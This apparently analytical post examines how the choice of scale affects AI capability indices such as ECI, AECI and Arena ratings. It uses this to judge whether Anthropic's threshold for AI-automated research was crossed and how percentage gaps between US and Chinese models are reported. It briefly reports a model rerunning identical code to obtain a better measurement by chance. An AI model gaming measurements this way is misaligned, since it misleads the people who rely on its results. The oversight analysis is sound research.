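A smooth rescaling shows what this would involve. Take $f(C) = -e^{-kC}$, which preserves the order but makes each successive unit worth less than the last, and assume that the frontier followed the two lines of Ho and colleagues exactly from January 2023 to November 2025. It then gained 15 months × 0.352 units a year = 0.44 units before April 2024, and 19 months × 0.689 units a year = 1.09 units afterwards, for a total of 1.53. The average speeds on the new scale are equal when

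$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.44k}}{1.25} = \frac{e^{-0.44k} - e^{-1.53k}}{1.58}$$

The solution is *k* ≈ 0.92. A unit at the top of the range is then worth $e^{-0.92 \times 1.53} \approx 0.24$ of a unit at the bottom, or about a quarter. The table compares this with a milder bend and with the conversion to minutes. (The rounded slopes give a ratio of 1.96 rather than 1.95.)

| Scale | Value of a unit at the top, relative to the bottom | Slope ratio |
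|---|---|---|
| Index units | 1 | 1.96 |
| $-e^{-0.56C}$ | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| $-e^{-0.92C}$ | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Predicted time horizon in minutes | 284 | 54 |

Time horizons make it easier to judge whether such a bend is plausible. Under the conversion formula, one doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 0.19 index units. With *k* = 0.92, each doubling would count for 16% less than the one before, and the step from four hours to eight would be a little over a third as large as the step from four minutes to eight. Many people would find that odd. But the bend isn't extreme for this field, because converting index units to minutes bends the scale four times as strongly in the opposite direction.

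Under the milder bend in the table, each doubling is 10% easier than the last, which is the kind of assumption behind superexponential forecasts. On that scale, the acceleration shrinks from 1.96 to 1.29. So someone who expects future doublings to get easier should probably attribute part of the 2024 speed-up to the same cause, rather than count it as separate evidence that AI research has become faster.

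However, the stronger bend is hard to accept for two reasons. First, it puts a ceiling on capability, because $-e^{-kC}$ never reaches zero, and by November 2025 the frontier would already have covered three-quarters of the distance from its January 2023 level to that ceiling. Second, it fits later data badly. On the ECI, the frontier rose from 153.1 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. One of the paper's units is about 24 ECI points, so on the bent scale, which removes the 2024 acceleration, progress would have slowed in 2026 to roughly half its earlier pace.

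No smooth rescaling can remove a sharp change of slope, because a unit represents almost the same amount of progress just before the change as just after. Even with *k* = 0.92, progress would still be about twice as fast immediately after the break as immediately before. But the existing data are too sparse to distinguish a sharp break from a gradual acceleration with much confidence. A single straight line on the bent scale would differ from the two original lines by at most about 3 ECI points, around the end of 2024, and the 90% interval for o1, released that December, is about 4 points wide.

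The rescaling that would work best has a kink at about 128 ECI points. It leaves the scale unchanged below that score and halves the value of every point above it. This would make progress roughly steady from 2023 to mid-2026 without imposing a ceiling, but it looks contrived unless there is a reason for the units to change at that score.

### A change in the tests at the same time

Lewis suggests that new benchmarks may have weighted the upper part of the scale towards the strengths of the newest models. Many benchmarks appeared around the time of the break, and most of them tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills one would expect reasoning models to have.

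Lewis points to the benchmarks' slopes as a sign of this. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards discriminate between models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Steeper slopes alone shouldn't create an acceleration, because the ECI's equation allows for them. But the fit includes a penalty that pulls the slopes towards zero, and without it the ratio rises from 1.5 to about two. If two is correct, the fit makes the gaps between models on the newer benchmarks a third too large. Correcting for this would reduce Epoch's ratio of 1.85 to about 1.4, assuming that the estimate of progress before the break depends only on the older benchmarks and the estimate after it only on the newer ones. This rough calculation suggests that the penalty could account for a good part of the acceleration, but probably not all of it.

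METR's time horizon also moves from one kind of task to another. The easiest quarter of its tasks are mostly single software actions, such as one small coding decision, and most of the rest are longer projects. A model has to get many actions right in a row to finish a project, so a small improvement in reliability on each action can greatly improve its chance of finishing. Lewis finds that scores on METR's tasks start rising faster once models pass about 25%, which is where the short tasks end. The ECI and the time horizon may therefore both show an acceleration in 2024 because both switched at a similar point to tests on which scores respond more to improvement. In that case, neither result is independent confirmation of the other.

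The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes lends this some support, since a steadily improving model should pass through it quickly. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, the time horizon was about 7 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and 39 minutes for o1 that December, so the frontier crossed most of this easy stretch during the year of the supposed acceleration. But fast growth continued afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025, which implies a doubling every 3.9 months since o1. An easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes can't explain the later growth, although a lasting difference between the two families of tasks could.

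METR's estimate of the trend has also changed with its tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes how METR first suggested a faster trend from only six models, then found stronger evidence for it after adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The faster estimate could reflect a real acceleration that better tests revealed, or an artefact that the new mix of tasks strengthened.

### How well the checks separate the two explanations

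Epoch's robustness checks mostly vary which models and dates enter the analysis, but Lewis's objection concerns the tests. The mathematics index comes closest to addressing that objection, because Epoch built it from answers to individual questions and it covers a narrower range of skills. Progress on this index still accelerated. But Lewis notes that its only older benchmark, MATH Level 5, discriminates 30% to 40% less sharply than the newer ones, so even this index combines tests that discriminate differently.

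WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it is of limited use as a control because this result fits both explanations. Epoch AI suggests that the cause is WeirdML's setting, which recent training has not targeted: models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Lewis would expect the same result because WeirdML is a single benchmark and its mix of tests didn't change. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real acceleration.

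Ho and colleagues tested the related worry that developers tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise. Using only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, they fitted the index separately to those that leading developers had publicly reported and those that developers hadn't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, about two months of progress at the recent rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that tuning to particular benchmarks didn't produce the acceleration. The comparison doesn't address the difference between old and new benchmarks, because it included only new ones.

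The strongest reason to believe in a real acceleration is that companies changed how they build models. According to Epoch AI, within a few months models began to write out their reasoning, developers let them use more computing power while answering, and training relied more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. These methods work especially well where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Epoch therefore warns that the speed-up may not extend to other kinds of work. Epoch and Lewis both think the gains may be concentrated in the skills that the newer benchmarks test, but they differ on whether to call that an acceleration in capability.

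Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation for the faster trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of METR's faster trend in February or March 2024, about six months before o1-preview, and notes that several models on it don't use this kind of reasoning. Epoch AI's own fit put the break in METR's trend in October 2024, with an acceleration of 40%. Non-reasoning models also sped up on the ECI. In the scores that Epoch used for a later analysis, the best non-reasoning model barely improved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the following year, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, reaching 137.6 with GPT-4.5, which is close to the pace of the reasoning models that followed.

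A more direct test would fit the index only to benchmarks that can distinguish between models both before and after the break, and check whether the slope still changes. Epoch acknowledges that few benchmarks have that range. Another check would repeat the search for a break with the clipped straight line in place of the logistic curve, since the two predict benchmark scores about equally well. If the ratio stayed near two with both, the choice of link function would be an unlikely cause of the acceleration, though the tilt towards reasoning tests could still explain it.

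### Has progress accelerated again since?

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier of reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. When o1-mini came out, the trend line for reasoning models was also about 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models, equivalent to almost nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two slopes cover different parts of the scale. The leading non-reasoning models score between 126 and 138 and the leading reasoning models between 137 and 162, so there is almost no overlap where one could check whether a point means the same for both.

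The frontier has followed a straight line within the reasoning era. This is relevant to a debate that began in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview seemed to many people to mark a second acceleration. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was too early to tell. Outside estimates put the model on the existing ECI trend, but on Anthropic's version of the index it represented about six months of progress in two.

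Todd suspected Anthropic's version included more coding and agentic (multi-step) tasks. A reader of the article replied that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, which Naam had converted to ECI points. So Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend for earlier Claude models and roughly on the trend for the leading models of all companies. The disagreement arose mainly from the choice of models for the trend line and had little to do with the scale. Todd thought Anthropic might have caught up, or might have used an unusually large amount of training compute that it couldn't keep increasing at the same rate.

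Todd also looked at whether AI was already speeding up AI research. Anthropic's researchers reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Todd preferred an outside estimate of 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, that productivity gain would raise the overall rate of progress by about 20%, far too little to explain the jump.

Revenue has a true zero, and its growth seemed to be accelerating. By Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of about eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so total growth would have sped up as Anthropic's share increased even if neither company's growth rate had changed. A change in the mix of companies can therefore make growth appear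 to accelerate even on a ratio scale, much as Lewis suspects new benchmarks made progress appear to accelerate on the ECI.

ECI scores from the following months showed no second break. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above Epoch's trend line when it came out in June. By mid-August the line was two points above Fable 5's score, and no new model had taken the lead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November, after Epoch had switched to its Bayesian method. The September trend line reaches 168.8 when extended to 3 December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 165 to 175 for a new leading model. A score well above 175 would suggest another acceleration on the ECI's scale, if the change of method hadn't moved the scores.

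## Can the slope of an index show whether a safety threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, lists AI that automates AI research as a dangerous capability. Anthropic looks for this capability partly by checking whether the slope of its models' scores on a capability index has increased. A steeper slope is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the threshold has been crossed. The threshold concerns what caused the progress as well as its pace, and "twice the pace" has no definite value until someone defines the spacing of the scale's units.

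### What counts as doubling

Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's models would cross the threshold if they could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or if automated research brought a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. To meet the second criterion, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares this rate with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such contributions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

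If an Anthropic model crossed the safety threshold while the company had a clear lead over its competitors, Anthropic would have to delay development until it could make a strong case that it had contained the catastrophic risk.

A footnote defines doubling as fitting two years of baseline progress into one. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies "effective compute" by 9. Twice the rate of progress would multiply it by 81:

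$$9^2 = 81, \qquad \frac{\ln 81}{\ln 9} = 2$$

The footnote therefore treats equal multiplications of effective compute as equal steps. Index points are equal steps in this sense only if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale. In Ho and colleagues' data, the gain per unit of log compute ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across families of Llama models. If the gain rose from 0.12 to 0.20 between two periods, a slope ratio of 2 on the index would correspond to a slope ratio of 1.2 in log effective compute, and if it fell from 0.20 to 0.12, the ratio would be 3.3.

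The two comparisons in the policy also behave differently under rescaling. Suppose we compare the frontier's current speed with the speed it would have now without AI's help. Both speeds apply at the same score *x*, so a rescaling *f* multiplies them by the same exchange rate, which cancels:

$$\frac{f'(x)\,x'_{\text{with AI}}}{f'(x)\,x'_{\text{without AI}}} = \frac{x'_{\text{with AI}}}{x'_{\text{without AI}}}$$

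The statement that AI is doubling the current pace of progress therefore holds on any smooth scale, but nobody can observe what the pace would be without AI. Anthropic can observe how fast its past models improved, but those models scored lower, so the exchange rates may not cancel.

The July revision made the historical comparison necessary. Anthropic had considered a case in which overall progress is steady or slowing, but still dramatically faster than it would be without AI tools. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. In the same note, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

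Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy relied less on an index. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the 2025 version referred to the rate of "effective scaling", and the February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant aggregate AI capabilities, which are harder to measure.

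### How Anthropic measured the bend

Five days after that clarification, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview introduced the slope measurement. Anthropic had previously relied on automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could hardly accelerate research. Mythos Preview did too well on the tasks for that argument to work. On one task, it sped up a piece of low-level code 399-fold. Anthropic equates a 4-fold speedup on this task with one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup with 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. Going from 4-fold to 200-fold therefore adds 7 hours, while going from 200-fold to 300-fold adds 32, so even within a single task, the relative size of two steps depends on whether they are measured in speedup or in hours of human work.

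The AECI adapts Epoch's method. Anthropic combined its own results with Epoch's public data in one fit. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sources, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

To measure the trend, Anthropic used only those of its own models that had advanced its frontier, each at its best-scoring setting. Like Ho and colleagues, it fitted two straight lines, and it repeated the fit with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the slopes ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3, so whether it exceeded 2 depended on where the break was placed. The table uses the slopes that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives for the two ends of that range. The last column shows how much an average point gained after the break would have to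 be worth, relative to one gained before it, for the ratio to be exactly 2.

| Break placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio | Value of a later point that gives a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 108% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 47% |

With the earlier break, stretching the upper part of the scale by 8% would be enough to turn "not quite double" into "double". Based on Lewis's figures, the public index could be distorted by a third, which is much more than 8%.

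Only one model, Mythos Preview, comes after the later break. The steeper line covers just 61 days, so an error of one point in that model's score changes the slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by 0.38. The release date matters just as much. If Anthropic had released the model two months later with the same score, the slope would have been half as steep and the ratio about 2.1.

Mythos Preview's score was also the least certain, because few benchmarks in the fit were hard enough for it. That score determines the later slope, and it is also the most sensitive to the choice of link function, because link functions differ most near a benchmark's ceiling.

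Anthropic's error bars come from refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets overlap heavily. For a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the items moves the result only half as much as drawing a whole new set would, because

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2}{0.8}} = \frac{1}{2}$$

If the index behaves roughly like an average, error bars that accounted for chance in which benchmarks exist would be about twice as wide. They would still not account for uncertainty about the link function.

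Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models, and found the slope ratio relatively stable. In another check, it refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This test is sensible because the newest model always has the fewest suitable benchmarks, but Anthropic gives no figures for it.

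Anthropic says that its greatest uncertainty is the selection of benchmarks, because another reasonable set could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. It is also more cautious in its conclusion than in its description of the checks, and says there that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. All the checks it describes keep the logistic curve.

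### Why Anthropic decided that the threshold was not crossed

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. It based this conclusion mainly on its staff's extensive use of Mythos Preview rather than on the index. The model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In one session, for example, it gave two confident, contradictory answers to a question that a single test could have settled. In another, it reran identical code many times to get a better measurement by chance.

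Anthropic gave four further reasons for thinking that the bend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI. One was that the people behind the gains it could identify said in interviews that the AI models of the time had not helped them significantly. If this is right, the exact size of the bend hardly matters, because the policy requires AI to be a cause. Anthropic admits that this is the reason it can least support in public, because the research details are sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more information.

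Anthropic also pointed out that the slope is backward-looking. Any AI contribution to building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show how much Mythos Preview itself will contribute to its successors. The measure will always lag by at least one model, whatever scale the index uses, because the lag depends only on the order of events.

The third argument concerned the fourfold productivity gain that technical staff had reported. Anthropic calculated that it would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power, and that doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power *e* of productivity, these figures imply

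$$40^{e} = 2 \;\Rightarrow\; e \approx 0.19, \qquad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3$$

so AI would be making progress about 30% faster. Todd's estimate, which turned a 1.6-fold productivity gain into 20% faster progress, implies a power of about 0.39. A fourfold gain would then make progress 1.7 times as fast, and a sixfold gain would double it. Both estimates put Mythos Preview below the threshold, but they disagree widely about the margin. This argument doesn't use index points at all. It compares progress with and without AI at the same moment, which is the comparison that survives rescaling.

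Anthropic looked into several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it followed up only on positive claims, so it could have found exaggerated contributions but not overlooked ones.

None of these arguments depends on the spacing of the AECI's units, so Anthropic could have used any monotone rescaling of the index and reached the same decision on the same evidence.

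### The measure after Mythos Preview

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was much closer to the trend than Mythos Preview. In the model's system card, Anthropic fitted a line through its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above this line, a lead of roughly one month, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, a lead of roughly five months.

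The baseline had changed, though, from the 15.5 to 15.7 points a year given in the Mythos Preview card to 13.6. A later slope of 28.8 is 1.86 times 15.5 but 2.1 times 13.6. Refitting the index would probably change the later slope too, so the new ratio may not have been above 2. But a rule that required action at exactly 2 would have to specify which estimate of the earlier slope to use.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio because it scored below Mythos Preview, and Anthropic counts only models that advance its frontier. The method can therefore register a jump immediately, but it leaves out any later model that returns to the old trend at a lower score. The result also depends on release order, since Opus 4.7 could have counted as a frontier model and made the change in slope smaller if it had come out before Mythos Preview.

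Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored 161.98, and Anthropic judged it to be roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview. But Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 with the trend before Mythos Preview. A model can be "on trend" and still continue an acceleration if that trend is steeper than the earlier one. The interval around Mythos 5.1's score, from 158.20 to 169.00, is 10.8 points wide, or about eight months of progress at the older rate of 15.7 points a year.

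The baseline can also rise when Anthropic attributes an acceleration to people, because it compares current progress with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant AI help. If it attributes the Mythos Preview jump to people, and if the models from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview count as three generations, their rate of 28.8 points a year could become the new baseline. A later acceleration would then have to reach about 58 points a year, instead of 31, to count as a doubling, even if Anthropic was right that people caused the earlier one.

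In August, Anthropic published a risk report that covered an unreleased model called Model 2. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead, about a month of progress. The difference was larger on CoBench, a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's researchers had solved, where Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and gave it few general skills. In that case, an index of general capability would understate the ability that the threshold concerns.

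Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that models' ability to automate research was accelerating. The company's overall judgement in August was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz finds this hard to reconcile with the straight lines on the AECI chart, and suggests that progress may be getting harder at the same time, which would hold the slope down.

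### What outside reviewers made of it

In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the research-automation section of Anthropic's previous risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6. The first assessed the report as it stood, and the second allowed for changes Anthropic planned to make. In the second, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had privately shared ECI results, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered these meaningful evidence of lower risk, but still needed evidence from outside the company to reach its conclusion.

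METR objected to Anthropic's argument and staff survey, not to the units of the index. Anthropic had mainly argued that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR replied that AI could accelerate progress enormously without doing so, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. A test of whether AI can replace every researcher would miss such an acceleration, which strengthens the case for monitoring the pace of progress directly.

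The survey was a weak substitute. Only 16 people estimated how likely Opus 4.6 was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer they could give was "<50%". Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, five again said it could already replace one or had an even chance of doing so within three months. The results thus barely changed, despite the largest jump Anthropic had measured on its index. Either the jump mattered little for this kind of work, or the survey was too coarse to detect it.

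METR recommended indicators that would give earlier warning, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar measure, the number of lines of code merged per engineer per day, which was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026. Unlike index points, lines of code have a true zero. But Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code by May 2026, and more code doesn't necessarily mean proportionately more progress.

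### A trigger or an alarm

A trigger obliges a company to act once a number reaches a set value, while an alarm obliges it only to find out more. If Anthropic used a slope ratio of 2 as a trigger, the outcome would depend on its choice of link function, benchmarks, breakpoint and baseline. Since most of the benchmarks are internal, outsiders couldn't recompute the result. Anthropic would also have an incentive to choose conventions that favoured it, or at least to believe that those were the most reasonable.

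Numerical triggers can work when they don't depend on the spacing of an index. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements from later training had accumulated. Effective compute has a true zero, though estimating it involves judgement. At the 9-fold annual growth in the policy's example, effective compute would reach the fourfold threshold about every seven and a half months, and at 81-fold growth about twice as often.

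A threshold on a level is also safer than one on a slope. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic regards about 85% on CoBench as the level of a model that could fully replace its research staff. Model 2, at 62.8%, is below that level under any monotone rescaling. Judging whether 85% is the right level also doesn't require equal steps between the two scores.

Anthropic uses the slope ratio to decide when to investigate. In the Mythos Preview card, it calls overall acceleration a "rule-out" measure. If there is no acceleration, AI-driven acceleration is probably absent too, and if there is some, Anthropic must investigate the cause. When the slope increased, Anthropic conducted interviews and examined claims of AI-made advances. For this purpose, it made little difference whether the true ratio was 1.86 or 4.3, and a false alarm would have taken some staff time.

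Taking reassurance from a straight line requires stronger assumptions. Steady progress on the AECI could be an acceleration on another scale. AI could also be speeding up research while other factors slow it down, leaving the slope unchanged. Anthropic decided in July that this second case would not count as crossing the threshold. That decision makes a straight line better evidence that Anthropic's models are below the threshold, but no better evidence that AI isn't speeding up research.

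Mowshowitz objects more generally that companies tend to revise a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. Thresholds were originally meant to settle in advance what a company would do if something happened, and Mowshowitz thinks it should be much harder to change the rules when that event is pending. Anthropic's changes resolved real ambiguities, but a threshold that needs repeated clarification as models approach it offers less protection than its numerical wording suggests, and a more precise index would not fix that.

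Anthropic describes the doubling as a "potential early warning" of effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a single year. Measured in logarithms, as in the policy's footnote, that is about 3 to 10 times the pace of the 9-fold example. An acceleration that large would probably be visible on almost any reasonable scale, but a slope calculated from finished models would reveal it only after it had begun.

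## How do policy documents and public arguments use index points and percentages?

Policy documents often express the gap between two AI models as a percentage of an index score, which requires a true zero that these indices don't have. Official evaluators in the United States mostly report the gap in months instead, and their figures are much more defensible. The assumption of equal steps is hardest to notice when an index is used to calculate another statistic, such as a price index, because the result is in familiar units.

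### A 2.7% lead in the Arena

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, states that the performance gap between US and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the best US model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The percentage comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models' answers is better. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those in chess. The best US model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

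In a rating system of this kind, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. Leaving ties aside, a model that leads by *d* points should win a vote with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

The table shows two invented models under three choices of zero.

| Ratings | Lead in points | Lead as a percentage | Votes the stronger model should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 and 1,300 | 100 | 8% | 64% |
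| 400 and 300 (1,000 subtracted from both) | 100 | 33% | 64% |
| 11,400 and 11,300 (10,000 added to both) | 100 | 0.9% | 64% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 39-point lead means that it should win about 56% of votes against the Chinese model. If Arena had set all its ratings 1,400 points lower, the two models would have 103 and 64, and the American lead would be 61%. The win rate, unlike the percentage lead, shows how close the models are in Arena's votes.

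Stanford HAI adds that the lead stayed "in the single digits" over the past year. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because at ratings around 1,450 a lead reaches 10% only at about 145 points, which is enough to win 70% of votes. A given point lead also becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise. The American lead in January 2024 was 103 points, or 9.26%. At the ratings of March 2026, 103 points would be only 7%, although the win rate would be identical.

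The two latest editions give different gaps for February 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model came close to the top. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 1.70%, and the 2026 edition gives 0.4%. The point gap for January 2024 in the table below comes from Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart based on the 2025 edition.

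| Month | Edition | Top US and Chinese ratings | Lead in points | Lead as a percentage | Votes the US model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | | 103 | 9.26% | 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 1,385 and 1,362 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 1,405 and 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 1,503 and 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The 2026 edition used ratings with "style control", a statistical correction for the length and formatting of answers, and R1's rating was 38 points higher than in the earlier edition. The restatement changed the February 2025 gap by 18 points, nearly half the gap in March 2026. Whichever edition one uses for February 2025, the American lead grew over the following 13 months. "Effectively closed" is fair only in comparison with 2023. In May of that year, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer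 than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). With that gap, GPT-4 would be expected to win about 85% or more of the votes between the two.

Policy briefs and news reports then repeat the percentages without the ratings needed to interpret them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a brief for policymakers, presents a fall from 11.9% to 5.4% in the gap between the first and tenth models as evidence of convergence. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the two countries had "collapsed to 2.7%", from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in benchmark scores, so they can't be compared with 2.7%, which is a percentage of an Arena rating. The 2025 edition of the index also dates them to the end of 2023, not May, and gives the smallest of the four gaps as 13.5 points, not 17.5. The matching figures for the end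 of 2024, 0.3 to 8.1 points, would have made a sound comparison.

Some errors are unrelated to scales. United Nations University placed six developers within 25 Arena points of each other, but Stanford HAI's 25-point figure covers only four of them, and all six span 79 points.

A point gap also doesn't mean the same thing on different scales. On the scale used by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation centre, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as they do on Arena's. In spring 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese model by 39 points on Arena and by 460 on CAISI's scale. The two comparisons use slightly different months and models, but most of the contrast comes from what the odds refer to. Arena's are the odds of winning a vote and CAISI's are the odds of solving a task, so two models can please voters almost equally while one solves many more hard problems.

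### Months behind in government evaluations

NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, says President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, which is why CAISI publishes these comparisons. CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag by matching the model to an older one, so the lag would stay the same under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order.

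The estimated lag depends on which tests are used. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI committed to its own set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two that developers could not have trained on. The difference between a lag of two months and one of eight comes from three of the nine benchmarks. V4 was 14 to 17 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on a set of hacking challenges, an unpublished programming test and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On the other six, it was at most five points behind, and on most of those it was ahead or nearly level.

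CAISI weights five domains equally, so the single hacking benchmark counts as much as three mathematics benchmarks together. Different weights could also have given a shorter lag from the same results, without any rescaling.

The charts in CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also carry a note that every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task. Readers can easily mistake this for triple the chance. Tripling the odds raises a 50% chance to 75% and a 90% chance to about 96%.

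A model's estimated lag can vary with the skill tested. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but four months behind in hacking, where it matched Claude Opus 4.6. Z.ai, the model's developer, placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished programming test.

In a joint report in November, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party drew a stronger conclusion. They wrote that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. As evidence, they cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The usual method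 of matching a model to an older one gives a lag of five months, only one month shorter than the assumed lag the committees reject.

The committees' concern makes more sense if "safely" is the important word. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so the risk depends on whether the model has passed a dangerous level of ability, which a lag of five or six months doesn't show. The claim that the open model matches Mythos Preview at building attack tools is relevant, and it would hold on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

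The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested the Chinese model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The assessment did not give a lag in months. Kimi K3 closed about a third of the distance between GLM-5.2 and the American frontier only if every step is equally hard, and averaging the steps already assumes something similar.

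Counting completed attacks avoids that assumption, because a count of successes has a true zero. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the strongest models gained full control of the program for 20 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did so for none. These counts are rough because there were so few attempts, but a reader can tell from them what the models did. The evaluation also includes a trend chart in index points, where Kimi K3's position is based on a single benchmark.

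### Ratios from normalised scores

Some indices rate companies or industries instead of AI models, and they combine scores that have no common unit. Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, proposes an index for investors and executives that measures how far a company's use of AI falls short of what its industry could achieve. One part rates how much of an industry's work AI could take over. Barr puts this ceiling for financial services at "approximately 2×" the ceiling for construction, and scores investment banking at 10.39 and construction at 4.26.

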